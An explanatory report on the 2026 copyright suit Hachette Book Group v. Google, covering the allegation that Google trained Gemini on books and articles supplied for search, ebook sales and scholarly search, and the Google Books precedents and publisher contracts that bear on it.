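# The allegation that Google trained Gemini on books supplied to it for limited use

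## What the publishers claim and the copyright law behind it

*Hachette Book Group v. Google* is a copyright suit over the use of books and journal articles to train Gemini, Google's family of generative AI models. Three publishers, a novelist and the novelist's company filed it on July 10, 2026, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Like most suits against AI companies, it alleges that the developer took text from the web or from pirate libraries. It also alleges that Google already held millions of the works for book search, ebook sales and scholarly search, and copied them again to train its models.

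Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on October 8, 2026, on whether to move the case to California, and reserved her decision. The hearing did not address the allegations, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026), and no ruling on them had appeared by early December.

### The plaintiffs and their central allegation

Hachette publishes novels, children's books and travel guides, Cengage publishes textbooks, and Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*. Scott Turow writes legal thrillers, and his company S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc. owns the copyrights to his published books. They are suing for themselves and for a proposed class, not yet approved by a judge, of people and companies who own registered copyrights in books and journal articles. The publishers had first planned to join the authors'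 existing case against Google in California, but the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google* says they sued separately to keep claims that fall outside the proposed class in that case.

The plaintiffs' central allegation, in paragraph 7 of Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), is that Google secretly copied millions of works that it had "obtained for strictly limited purposes" through its own services. They name three of these services. Google Books lets people search the text of books and see short extracts. Google Play Books is an ebook store, and publishers and authors supply it with complete digital files to sell. Google Scholar is a search engine for academic literature, and publishers give it access to the full text of articles so that readers can find them. The plaintiffs say the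 owners never agreed to AI training in any of these cases. In this report, a limited-purpose copy is one that Google held for one service and allegedly used for another.

The plaintiffs define "Gemini" to include LaMDA, PaLM and Bard, the Google models and chatbot that came before it, so the allegation is broader than it first appears. In their more specific allegations, they say that Google used the limited-purpose copies to train "early iterations" of the models. Proof about a model from 2021 could therefore satisfy the wording of the claim without showing what today's Gemini was trained on.

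The allegation about books supplied for limited use is less specific than the piracy allegation because the plaintiffs cannot yet trace particular books. They plead everything beyond their own affairs "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts that the other side holds, and they concede that they do not know all the works Google copied, how often, or where it kept the copies. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs list 17 sample titles, from Turow's *Presumed Innocent* to an article on liver cancer. They say that all 17 were in Z-Library, a pirate collection whose text turned up in one of Google's web datasets. They do not say which Google service held a copy of any of the 17, or who supplied it. They rely instead on quotations from internal Google documents, mainly about Google Play Books.

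### Four counts, and why the first stands apart

The complaint makes four legal claims, or counts. In Count I the plaintiffs allege that Google infringed their copyrights by copying works from Google Books and other Google services. In Count II they allege that it infringed them by downloading datasets of scraped web pages that contained books from pirate sites and text from behind paywalls. In Count III they allege that Google copied the works many more times while developing and training its models. In Count IV they allege that it violated a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, by removing or altering copyright notices, authors' names and similar details.

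Counts I and II both concern how Google gathered its material, and the plaintiffs say of both that the copying was unlawful "regardless of any subsequent use of those copies in model training". Google Play Books had permission to hold the files in its store, so Count I depends on what that permission covered. That question hardly arises for the pirated scrape in Count II, since nobody suggests that Z-Library had permission to give books to anyone.

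Count III concerns a later act than Count I. If Google had copied a million ebooks from the store into a training collection and then abandoned the project, the publishers would have a claim under Count I but not Count III. The proposed class likewise includes owners whose works Google copied from its services, downloaded in web scrapes, or reproduced in training, and any one of these is enough. Count IV requires that Google intentionally removed the information and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement, whether or not Google made a copy.

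The publishers probably divided their claims this way so that they could still win if a court decides that training itself is lawful. This is an inference, since they do not explain their drafting. Money is a less likely reason, because the Copyright Act allows only one award of statutory damages per work against an infringer, however many times the infringer copied that work. The award is normally between $750 and $30,000, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A publisher that won on all of the first three counts would still receive only one such award for each novel.

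Google rejects the separation, at least when arguing about venue. In a letter to the judge on Google's behalf, *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference*, Nikolaides (2026) lists "works copied but not used to train" among the theories the plaintiffs have added, and argues that all of them arise from the same process of training the same models. The same reasoning would help Google on the merits, because if taking a book out of the store is just the first step of training, a court might judge both steps by the purpose of the second.

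### How training copies text

Whether it makes sense to separate those steps depends on what happens in training. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the model until those probabilities fit real writing. In its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, issued in a suit by authors against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began by observing that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data, which makes copyrighted work tempting to developers.

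The developer first collects a large body of text, called a corpus, and uses software to clean it. When Google made C4, a web dataset that figures in Count II, it removed gibberish, menus, duplicate passages and lines containing phrases such as "terms of use". The plaintiffs allege that copyright notices were removed during this general kind of cleaning. Next, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and stores each as a number.

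The system then loads the tokens in batches for training, and at each position the model estimates which token comes next. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The jury returned its verdict", and the model gives "verdict" a probability of 0.6 after processing the first four words. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that followed, here −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. The system slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. Repeated over billions of passages, these adjustments produce a model that can write fluent prose.

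Training a model involves repeatedly copying works, even though the finished model consists of parameters rather than stored books. The main official analysis is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, which is advisory and does not bind courts. Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* summarizes the early steps as collecting, downloading, reformatting and transferring works into datasets, any of which can involve several copies. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) adds that the developer copies the dataset to high-performance storage before training, and that the system makes temporary copies as it shows the works to the model in batches. A model can also memorize some passages closely enough to reproduce them, and according to the office, parameters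 that hold such passages could themselves count as copies.

The plaintiffs place moving a book from a Google service into the training corpus under Count I. Count III covers the later steps of copying the book into memory, converting it into tokens and feeding it to the model, which they say Google repeats for each new model. The early copy is legally simpler. US law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for more than a transitory period, so a defendant can at least argue that text held in a computer's memory for a moment does not qualify. A file saved in a training corpus leaves little room for that argument. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* reports the office's view that building a dataset involves the owner's rights even if the developer deletes the data soon after use.

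The plaintiffs assume that somebody made a distinct set of copies from the services and that training began from those copies. Only evidence from Google can show whether that happened. If Google's training software instead read the text directly from the systems that already stored it, Count I would be much harder to distinguish from Count III.

### Reproduction, license and fair use

All three copying counts rest on the reproduction right, the copyright owner's exclusive right to make copies of the work. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) explains that a basic case of infringement requires a plaintiff to show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. The plaintiff does not have to show that the copier sold anything or showed the copy to anyone, so the plaintiffs can treat an unseen transfer between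 two Google systems as an infringement in its own right. The Copyright Office adds a condition, saying that the acts involved in building a generative model may infringe "absent a license or other defense".

A license is the owner's permission to use a work, and its scope is the set of uses it covers. A publisher that lets a shop store a file and sell copies to readers has permitted the copying needed for that business, but that alone does not permit the shop to print a paperback or commission a translation. A licensee that copies beyond the scope is in roughly the same position as someone with no license, who infringes unless another defense applies.

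Fair use is the other defense that matters here. It allows some copying without permission, and a court decides whether it applies by weighing four statutory factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favor.
2. The nature of the work. Novels such as Turow's generally get stronger protection than factual writing such as Elsevier's research articles.
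3. How much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was. Copying a whole book weighs against fair use, though less so if the purpose requires it. The U.S. Copyright Office also gives separate attention to how much the defendant makes available to the public.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The plaintiffs focus mostly on the fourth fair use factor. They say that Google displaced sales and avoided paying for licenses, and that Gemini now produces summaries, imitations and study guides that compete with the originals. TheWrap's *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI* highlights the licensing argument, noting that AI companies increasingly pay publishers for training material. For limited-purpose copies, this looks like a better argument than lost sales, because Google already had the ebook file and it is not obvious that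 it would have bought another. The publisher more plausibly lost a fee for a new use of the same file.

Permission and fair use are separate defenses, and a defendant needs only one. Fair use requires no license. Google scanned millions of library books without asking their copyright owners, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that its copying for search was fair. A use outside the terms of a license may also be fair. If an employee of an ebook store quotes three lines of a novel in a review, the agreement to sell the novel probably does not cover the quotation, but the quotation is very likely fair use. So even if the plaintiffs prove that every agreement with Google covered only search or sales, they could still lose Count I, because fair use would remain available as a defense.

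### The missing agreements

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs emphasize the limits on Google's use of the works but say little about where those limits are written down. They refer to years of negotiation over "limited-scope use" and to works obtained for an "expressly limited purpose", but they quote no clause of any agreement under which a publisher or author supplied works to Google. They also do not plead breach of contract, perhaps because such a claim would bring in terms that favor Google.

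Nikolaides tells the judge on Google's behalf that the company has contracts with named plaintiffs that specify California courts, and complains that the plaintiffs allude to a license specifying New York without identifying it. He does not quote any terms in these contracts on what Google may do with the text. A broadly worded permission might cover training and defeat Count I for the works concerned before a court considered fair use. If the permission is narrow, Google would have to rely on fair use, as it would for any book it scanned from a library without the copyright owner's agreement.

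The claim therefore depends on the arrangement through which Google got each work and the terms of that arrangement. Where those terms did not cover training, the claim also depends on how much that counts against a fair-use defense, which does not require the owner's permission.

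## Books scanned from libraries and the 2015 ruling that allowed it

Google scanned millions of the books in Google Books without an agreement with the copyright owner. It borrowed them from research libraries for what it called the Library Project. Since no publisher or author set terms for these scans, any limits on what Google may do with them come mainly from copyright law.

### How the scanning worked

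Google announced its first agreements with libraries in 2004. By the time authors and publishers sued the following year, its partners included Michigan, Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the New York Public Library. Each library chose books from its collection. Google scanned the pages, converted the images into machine-readable text with software, and built an index of the words. It also kept the page images, partly to produce better text as the software improved, according to the Second Circuit's 2015 appeals ruling in the authors' case, *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc*. Long before it had a chatbot, Google therefore had these books as plain text, which is the form a developer needs for training.

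Google had scanned more than 12 million books by March 2011, according to the trial judge, Denny Chin, in *Authors Guild v. Google Inc* (2011). In November 2013 Chin put the total at more than 20 million. Most were nonfiction and out of print. Some were already out of copyright, so not all of them could support an infringement claim.

In return, each library could download copies of its own books, as images and as text. The libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million copies by the time of the appeal. The Authors Guild, an organization of published writers that helped bring the suit, later told the Supreme Court that Google was compensating the libraries with digital copies.

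The contracts required the libraries to obey copyright law and keep their copies from spreading to the public. Michigan, for example, had to restrict automated access to its copies and make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from downloading them for commercial purposes. The passages of the Michigan contract that the Second Circuit quoted place no similar limit on Google, except that both parties agreed to follow copyright law. A library could not have licensed the text to Google anyway, because owning a copy of a book does not include the right to reproduce it.

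### The settlement that would have licensed computer use

The authors sued Google on September 20, 2005, on behalf of a proposed class, and five publishers filed their own suit a month later. Both suits sought an injunction, and the authors also sought damages. Google's main defense was fair use.

The two sides began negotiating in 2006, filed a proposed settlement in 2008, and revised it in November 2009 after hundreds of objections. Google would have paid at least $45 million for books it had already scanned. It would also have paid out 63 percent of its revenue from selling access to the books and from advertising beside them.

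The *Amended Settlement Agreement* (2009) bears on Gemini because it covered non-display uses, in which computers process a book's text without showing it to readers. Copyright owners would have authorized such uses in Google Books and in Google's other products, including future ones. The parties defined non-display uses as those that did not display "Expression" to the public, which for protected text meant three or more consecutive words. Most of their examples were modest, such as listing the number or location of search matches, but the last was "internal research and development using Digital Copies". The parties did not mention training a language model, though training one inside the company would probably have fallen within that wording.

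Owners would have had little power to prevent non-display uses of their books. Google would have needed express permission to display an in-print book, but not to make non-display uses of it. To stop those uses, an owner would have had to request removal of the scan by March 9, 2012. If the request came after April 5, 2011, Google could still have used the scan to supply libraries and a shared research collection.

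The parties set stricter limits on output. Google promised not to display summaries, abstracts or compilations that it had created using the digital copies of the books. Showing a user a chatbot's summary of a novel might have broken that promise even if the training was permitted.

The shared collection, which the parties called the research corpus, was to contain all the library scans except those that owners had withdrawn. Up to two institutions could host it, with Google as a possible third. Researchers could use it for "non-consumptive research", meaning computational analysis in which nobody reads substantial parts of a book for its content. The parties' examples included linguistic analysis, automated translation and natural language processing. Access was mainly for people at universities, nonprofit organizations and government agencies. A company needed written consent from both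 Google and a new registry representing the owners.

The commercial rules for this research would have been hard to apply to a language model. Researchers could commercially exploit any algorithms they developed on the corpus, but they needed consent to make direct commercial use of information extracted from the books. The software that trains a model is plainly an algorithm. The trained parameters look more like extracted information, although a developer could dispute that. Google probably would not have needed to settle how to classify them, because its internal research already counted as non-display use.

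Chin rejected the agreement on March 22, 2011, writing that it "would simply go too far". The authors had sued over scanning and short extracts, but the agreement would have set up a business based on whole books and released Google from claims well beyond those in the case. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (2011) also reports his concern that Google would gain a de facto monopoly over works whose owners had not come forward. According to Writer Beware, a blog for authors, he thought many of the objections would ease if the agreement covered only owners who chose to join.

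Chin noted the right to non-display use of in-print books when he summarized the agreement, but he was deciding whether the terms were fair to the class, not whether Google needed permission for that use. Since the agreement never took effect, Google cannot rely on it as a license. The publishers could cite it as evidence that Google once thought non-display rights worth bargaining for. That evidence is weak, because Google maintained in the agreement that its conduct had always been lawful, and a company may pay to end a suit it expects to win.

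### The publishers' settlement of 2012

The five publishers (McGraw-Hill, Pearson Education, Penguin, John Wiley and Simon & Schuster) settled their suit on October 4, 2012. None of them is among the publishers now suing in New York. The settlement did not need a judge's approval because the parties were settling only for themselves, not for a class.

Few of the terms are public. The Authors Guild's *Publishers Drop Mass Book Digitization Suit Against Google. Authors' Class-Action Continues* (2012) reproduces the joint press release, which says US publishers could choose to remove the books and journals Google had scanned for the Library Project or make them available. A publisher that left its works in could have a digital copy for its own use. The Laboratorium's *Google and Publishers Settle; Authors Soldier On* (2012), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, adds that publishers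 would own the scans they received and have "broad" rights to sell them. According to the post, little would change in practice, because Google already let publishers opt out.

The settlement may cover more publishers than those that signed it. *Google and Publishers Settle Long-Running Library Scan Lawsuit* (Beattie, 2012) quotes Tom Allen, then head of the Association of American Publishers, as saying that it covered US publishers belonging to one of several trade associations. Hachette, Cengage or Elsevier could perhaps have used its terms without signing it. The public terms don't address non-display use, and the parties kept the rest confidential. A confidential clause on that subject could help either side, at least for the publishers it covered.

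### What the appeals court decided

The authors continued the lawsuit alone. Chin ruled in November 2013 that Google's copying was fair use, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed on October 16, 2015. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, went through the four fair-use factors in order and then dealt separately with security and the libraries' copies.

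**Purpose.** Leval required a copier to justify the copying. He explained that having a different message is not enough, since a writer is not necessarily free to take another's expression wholesale just because it conveys the new message well. Google's justification was that it gave the public otherwise unavailable information about the books, such as which ones contain a given term and how often. Leval called copying for this kind of search highly transformative.

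He drew on *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, which the same court had decided in June 2014. HathiTrust is a digital library in which universities pooled the scans that Google had made for them. It held more than ten million works and had about 80 member institutions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. Its search results normally gave only page numbers and the number of matches (Tushnet, *Success has many copies*, 2014). The judges found that a searchable full-text database was "a quintessentially transformative use". They accepted the copying of whole books because it was "reasonably necessary" for that search (quoted in Authors Alliance, *HathiTrust Wins Big Victory for Authors in Authors Guild Case*, 2014).

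The judges in *HathiTrust* considered three uses of the same scanned collection separately, so approving one did not automatically allow the others. The Association of Research Libraries (2014) reports that they approved both search and, for people with print disabilities, access, but sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue over preservation copies.

Unlike HathiTrust, Google was a business and showed short extracts, called snippets. Leval found that snippets helped readers judge whether a book was relevant to their search. For example, a reader looking for books on Einstein's theories may find 39 mentions of "Einstein" in one book, and a snippet can show that Einstein is the author's cat. He gave little weight to Google's commercial motive because publishers of reviews, histories and news reports also make many fair uses for profit.

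**Nature of the work.** This factor made almost no difference. Leval treated the three authors' books as factual but said his view would have been the same if they were fiction.

**Amount copied.** Google had copied every word, and Leval accepted that it had to, because a search of partial texts could not reliably tell anyone whether a term appeared in a book. For him, the more important question was how much the public could read. Google had restricted that in several ways:

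- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page.
- Each search term produced at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page, and repeating the search produced the same ones.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, which together came to about 22 percent of the text.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.

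The authors' lawyers had people run searches for weeks to see how much text they could extract. They never got as much as 16 percent of any book, and the fragments were mostly scattered. Leval added that a coherent block of that size would raise "a very different question".

Leval conceded that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but he ruled that only a meaningful or significant effect on the market would count against Google. Many of those sales would be lost because a snippet supplied a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. For example, a student might find the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in a snippet and then not buy the biography.

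The authors also argued that Google was taking over a market for licenses, citing the rejected settlement and the program through which publishers themselves supply books to Google. The Second Circuit answered that those arrangements let people read substantial parts of books and did not give authors an exclusive right to supply information about their works. The plaintiffs in the New York case rely on a different market, in licenses for AI training, which was not at issue in 2015.

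The authors warned that hackers might steal the scans and release them. Leval agreed in theory that a copier who carelessly exposed books to theft might lose a fair-use defense. But Google had shown that it kept the scans on computers walled off from public internet access, and the authors could not identify any thefts. That finding concerned the storage system of the time. The New York plaintiffs say they do not know who had access to Google's training copies or how they were protected, so a court would need new evidence about any copies outside the original system.

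The court also held that Google could give each library copies of that library's own books, because the libraries had agreed to use the copies lawfully. A library that used its copies to infringe copyright might be liable, and so might Google if it had known about the infringement or encouraged it.

### Two readings of the ruling

Leval held that making a complete digital copy was fair use for the purpose of "providing the public with its search and snippet view functions", on the condition that snippet view kept its existing design. This was narrower than a general permission for Google to scan books.

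Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs rely on those words to argue that the copying was fair "only" because Google made the scans for search and snippets, and that Google Books remains lawful on the premise that Google provides a free searchable index "and nothing else". They conclude that copying the scans for AI training is a separate act that the court never approved.

Several parts of the opinion support the publishers. Leval found Google's copying justified because it provided information about the books, and a model that writes new prose is usually doing something else. In discussing the libraries, he also assumed that someone can later use a lawfully made copy unlawfully. The publishers can also quote Google (2016), which described Google Books as "a dramatically new way to find books of interest" when it asked the Supreme Court to let the ruling stand. The Court declined to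 hear the case that April.

The reading that favors Google relies on Leval's reasoning rather than his concluding words. He accepted that a profit-seeking company could copy millions of entire books without permission, process them by computer and keep the copies, as long as the public could not use the result as a substitute for the books. On this reading, training is another non-display use, and a court should judge it by its purpose and by what reaches the public.

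The strongest support for this reading is Google's n-gram tool, which uses the scanned books to chart how often words and phrases appear over the centuries. Leval discussed it with other kinds of text mining and counted it in favor of a transformative purpose. The plaintiffs' phrase "nothing else" is too strong, because the court knew that Google was using the scans for statistics as well as search and considered this a benefit. A language model also depends on statistical patterns in text, but it can produce summaries, stories and study guides, while the n-gram tool reports facts about word use. Leval did not have to decide whether that difference matters.

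The narrower reading of the holding is sounder, since the court ruled only on the uses before it. But this reading helps the plaintiffs less than their wording suggests, because a ruling that one use is fair does not make every other use an infringement. Google must still prove that training is fair use, and it can draw on much of Leval's reasoning to do so.

The ruling would apply to the new case only as precedent, because Hachette and its co-plaintiffs were not parties to the 2015 appeal and the Second Circuit had earlier set aside the certification of a class of authors. Judges in New York must follow the ruling. If the case moves to California, as Google wants, the judge there could find the ruling persuasive but would not have to follow it.

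### Two statements about Google Books that do not match

Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs describe Google Books in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 55, they say that publishers and authors "provided Google with massive amounts of copyrighted works" for the limited purpose of making them searchable. In the next paragraph, they say that Google did not get their permission to copy their works "for any purpose" when it began assembling Google Books.

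Both statements can be true of different books. Paragraph 55 fits the books that publishers supply through the Partner Program, and paragraph 56 fits the library scans. The plaintiffs do not separate the two groups, and they blur the distinction further by saying that Google negotiated "limited-scope use" with its publishing, author and library partners alike.

The difference affects what the plaintiffs have to prove. For a library scan, unlike a file that a publisher supplied, there is normally no agreement to interpret. The plaintiffs would not need to produce a contract, and Google could not rely on a broad license as a defense. But the plaintiffs also could not say that Google broke the terms on which they gave it the book. The 2015 ruling limited what the court approved, but Google did not promise the owners anything by winning the case.

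Some books may belong to both groups. Google could have both a library scan and a publisher's file of the same title. Since 2012, publishers have also been able to make library scans available through Google's services, so a publisher may have given permission for a copy that Google originally made without it. To apply either paragraph to a particular book, the plaintiffs would need to know which copy Google used for training. The internal documents they quote on the legal risks of training do not mention the library scans.

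## Files that publishers supplied for previews, ebook sales and scholarly search

Publishers supplied Google with many other works through the Partner Program, which provides previews in Google Books, and through Google Scholar and Google Play Books. Unlike the library scans, these works should have come with some permission from the publishers that can be examined. Google's program policies for books, and its instructions on previews, prices and settings, do not mention training an AI model.

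### Previews in Google Books

Google opened its book search in the fall of 2004 and drew the books from libraries and publishers. Google reported in an early overview that most major US and UK publishers had joined its Partner Program, and it offered to help them promote their books and sell more of them. Google's *Information for Publishers and Authors*, archived in December 2008, presented the program as a way to "reach a new audience of readers".

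A publisher that joins opens an account in the Partner Center, the website where it manages its books. It uploads each book as a PDF, which preserves the printed page, or an EPUB, whose text usually reflows to fit the screen. Google requires the whole book, even if readers will see only part of it, and scans the full text so that a search for any word in the book can lead a reader to it. The publisher decides how much of the book people can browse, from 20 to 100 percent, and Google disables copying, saving and printing on the preview pages.

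A publisher that lets people browse 80 pages of a 400-page novel still gives Google all 400, because Google needs the rest for its index. The preview limit restricts what readers can see, but Google has the complete book, which is why the Partner Program could have been a source of training text.

The stated purpose is a little wider than the one Hachette Book Group and the others describe, which is making books searchable in Google Books. Google tells publishers that it has combined the Google Books index with its main web search index. A publisher that read this knew its text would be used in at least one other Google product. Web search also helps people search for books and sends readers to them, so a court could easily treat the purpose as the same. Still, it would be hard to argue that the permission covered only the Google Books website.

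In an older FAQ for publishers, Google promised that they could remove any of their books from Google Books at any time, and said that it kept all the material on secure servers. Neither assurance covers copies that another team at Google might already have made. If Google had copied a novel into a training corpus in 2021 and the publisher withdrew it in 2022, the novel would disappear from search, but the corpus and any model trained on it would stay the same unless Google changed them.

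### Full-text access for Google Scholar

Google does not accept journals or magazines in the Partner Program, so Elsevier could have used it to supply textbooks but not journal articles. The plaintiffs point to Google Scholar, which opened in November 2004, as the way its articles reached Google.

They say in one paragraph that Google has "access to full digital copies of millions of journal articles" and uses them to direct readers to lawful copies. Elsevier, for instance, distributes its articles through ScienceDirect, a subscription database. It benefits when Google indexes the full text because a researcher may search for a phrase that appears only in the body of an article, find the article, and read it through a university's subscription.

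The plaintiffs do not say whether publishers sign an agreement for scholarly search. They refer to "participating publishers" and to years of negotiation with Google, which suggests a contract. The word "access" suggests a less formal arrangement, in which a publisher lets Google's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, read articles that other visitors have to pay for. But the plaintiffs also say that publishers give Google "access" to the ebooks in its store, which publishers upload, so the word doesn't establish which arrangement they mean.

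If there is a contract, the analysis starts with its wording. If there is only technical access, Google would probably have to rely on an implied license, which is a permission that a court infers from how the two sides behaved. A publisher that opens a paywalled article to a search crawler has fairly clearly agreed to indexing, but it is much harder to infer that the publisher also agreed to chatbot training, particularly if it gave access before such chatbots were on sale.

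An implied license would also make the owners' objections more important. An owner can usually narrow an informal, unpaid permission by objecting to a new use, whereas a party to a signed contract normally cannot change its terms alone. The plaintiffs allege that copyright owners told Google it could not use works from these programs for anything else, including AI training, but they do not say who told Google this or when.

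How Google obtained a text also determines whether its publisher had any technical means of refusing. Website owners can refuse the use of their pages in future Gemini training through Google-Extended, a setting in robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers a site's instructions. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* points out that this setting has no effect on books supplied directly to Google. It also notes that Google cited such controls in a June 2026 policy paper defending training on public web data. The setting could in principle apply to articles on a publisher's own site, if Google collected them by crawling. But it would have come too late for the early models, because Google introduced it in September 2023, two years after presenting LaMDA.

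### Complete ebooks for Google Play Books

Google began selling ebooks on December 6, 2010, in what it then called the Google eBookstore. It built the store on the Partner Program. Publishers Lunch (2009) had reported that Google planned to link sales to the existing preview program and might offer hundreds of thousands of ebooks, including through other retailers' websites.

In a discussion under The Laboratorium's *GBS* (2010), James Grimmelmann explained that Google's ebook terms were an addendum to a publisher's existing Partner Agreement. Either side could end the addendum with 30 days' written notice, and the Partner Agreement would continue unless the notice ended that too. A publisher could therefore stop selling ebooks through Google but keep supplying previews under the Partner Agreement. In France, Google similarly asked its book-search partners to sign an amendment before it sold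 their ebooks, according to The Bookseller's *Google Play to launch in France*.

Google still requires publishers that sell an ebook on Google Play to offer a preview of it on Google Books, although they can offer a preview without selling the ebook. A book in the store is therefore normally in both programs, and the contract for one may affect what Google can do with a file supplied for the other.

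Google prefers EPUB files for the store. When there is no EPUB, it accepts a PDF, preferably one with a text layer so that it doesn't have to recognize the words in an image. It has also converted selected books to EPUB itself, and Google's *The Settings tab* explains how a publisher can decline to use that version. Google thus had permission to make some copies in new formats as part of running the store. An EPUB is close to ideal for a training corpus because the words are in reading order and there are none of the errors that software makes when it reads a scanned page.

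For each book, publishers can apply digital rights management (encryption that stops buyers from copying or printing an ebook), choose how much text buyers may copy and paste, and choose the countries where people can preview the book. These settings restrict customers, not what Google's own engineers may do with the file, and it would be a stretch to read a limit on copying and pasting as a ban on training.

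The settings show that publishers bargained over small uses. According to press coverage quoted at The Laboratorium, Google launched the store without letting readers copy or print because too many publishers had objected. Publishers that worried about a reader printing a chapter would probably have objected to AI training if Google had asked. That is evidence of what they would have wanted, but a court would still have to look at their contracts.

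From the start, the largest publishers, including Hachette, sold ebooks on the agency model, setting the price and keeping about 70 percent of it. Other publishers recommended a price and got about 52 percent of it. Google explains in its terms for ebook buyers that in an agency sale the customer buys from the publisher, with Google acting as the publisher's agent. Hachette might argue that Google therefore held the file to do Hachette's business, since an agent ordinarily has to use what it is given for the principal's benefit. But the contract defines the agent's job and could allow Google other uses.

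Google introduced updated terms in 2019. According to its *Revenue Split FAQs*, publishers that accept them get a 70 percent revenue share in more than 60 countries, while those that have not accepted them generally stay at 52 percent. At least two sets of standard terms have therefore been in force at once, both written before LaMDA. Publishers accept the new terms in their Partner Center accounts, where a company managing the account for a publisher can neither view nor accept them.

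### Whether the terms could cover training

The most direct statement about rights in Google's public instructions is that publishers keep their copyright and Google receives none of it. This helps the plaintiffs less than it may appear to, because an owner keeps the copyright even after granting a very broad license. A clause reserving every right not expressly granted would help them much more, because silence about training would then count as a refusal.

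Publishers agreed to let Google copy whole books and process every word by computer, so Google's best argument from its public instructions would be that training is more processing of the same kind. But Google explains that it scans the text to match books to searches, and permission for that does not naturally extend to building a product that writes novels.

Google would have a stronger argument if a clause allowed it to use the files to improve its services. The January 2022 version of its general terms of service, *Privacy & Terms*, has a section on permission to use content that people upload. The May 2024 version has a section on developing and improving Google's services, defined broadly enough to include apps, platforms and devices. If such terms governed book files, Google could argue that Gemini was one of the services it was improving.

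There is no good reason yet to think that Google's general terms govern the publishers' files. Publishers agree to separate terms when they open a Partner Center account, and these two versions of the general terms are for European countries. Even if the publishers' own terms had a clause about improving services, its meaning could be disputed. Using a book to fix errors in book search clearly improves a service that the publisher joined. Using it to train a general chatbot might count as improvement only if "services" means everything Google makes.

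Google also reserves the right to change its program policies at any time and makes publishers responsible for keeping track of changes, though it promises to email account holders about changes to the store's policies. Google could conceivably add a policy on training. But a new policy would do little to cover models Google had already trained, and a publisher would object that Google cannot expand a copyright license by changing its own policies.

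By August 2026 the store's policies included a passage on Book insights, an AI feature that lets readers ask questions about an ebook they have bought or rented. The wording on refunds and sales reports was the same in May 2024, before Book insights existed. The feature reached publishers' ebooks on July 6, 2026, four days before Hachette and the others sued. It was built with Gemini and by September covered more than a million English-language ebooks, according to Google's announcement, *Book insights in Google Play Books is now available* (Dikker, 2026).

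Publishers' books are included in the feature unless they opt out. Indie Author Magazine's *Indie Author Platforms Announce New Features, Updates* reports that opting out after July 6 affects only future sales, so anyone who bought the ebook while the feature was on can keep the feature. Google seems to have assumed that its existing agreements, along with an email and a chance to decline, gave it enough permission. Amazon went further with similar features for its own ebooks, telling the Authors Guild that they were a natural expansion of the search tool in each book and needed no additional license.

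Google worked with publishers before launching a second AI product. *Expert Intelligence* (Johnson and Houghteling, 2026) describes a service that lets people add ebooks they have bought from Google Play to Gemini Notebook, a research tool, and ask questions about them. It started on August 27, 2026, with more than 100,000 books from publishers including Macmillan and Penguin Random House. Google and the publishers agreed on controls, such as requiring each collaborator on a shared notebook to own the book. Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier are not among the publishers named, though the list is not complete. *Google Launches Licensed Version of Applying AI to Individual eBooks* (Cader, 2026) calls the platform "licensed".

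Expert Intelligence and Book insights are weak evidence for either side. The plaintiffs could cite Expert Intelligence as a sign that Google knows it needs a license to use store ebooks with AI, and Google could cite Book insights as a sign that publishers accept AI features under the ordinary terms. But both products answer questions for people who have the book, and software can do that without training on the book, by giving the model the relevant text along with the question. Both also appeared in 2026, so they are poor evidence of what a publisher and Google meant by an agreement they made in 2010 or 2019.

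Kobo, a competitor of Google Play Books, dealt with AI openly by adding a clause about it to its terms for authors, some of whom complained. Engadget's *AI might undermine one of the better alternatives to the Kindle* reports that Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, answered that the company wanted to connect readers with books and streamline moderation, and was "completely uninterested in creating new content using authors' books". If Google's terms contain no such clause, the comparison would help the publishers a little, although Google's terms date from 2019, before AI became a subject of dispute, and Kobo wrote its clause afterwards.

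### Contracts that large publishers may have negotiated

The standard terms may not apply to the plaintiffs. Google told reporters in 2010 that the revenue split could vary with each publisher's deal, and Grimmelmann believed that the Partner Agreements varied too. Google still tells publishers not to set a preview below the minimum in "your agreement", which makes sense if the minimum varies between publishers. In an internal document quoted in the complaint, Google refers to "restrictive licenses" for "certain" partner books, which suggests that the licenses for other books were looser.

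Hachette's contract with Google could therefore be stricter or looser than the standard one. The parties should at least have access to the contracts. Google requires a direct agreement with every publisher in the store, even one that delivers its files through a distributor, so there should be a contract for each ebook it sells.

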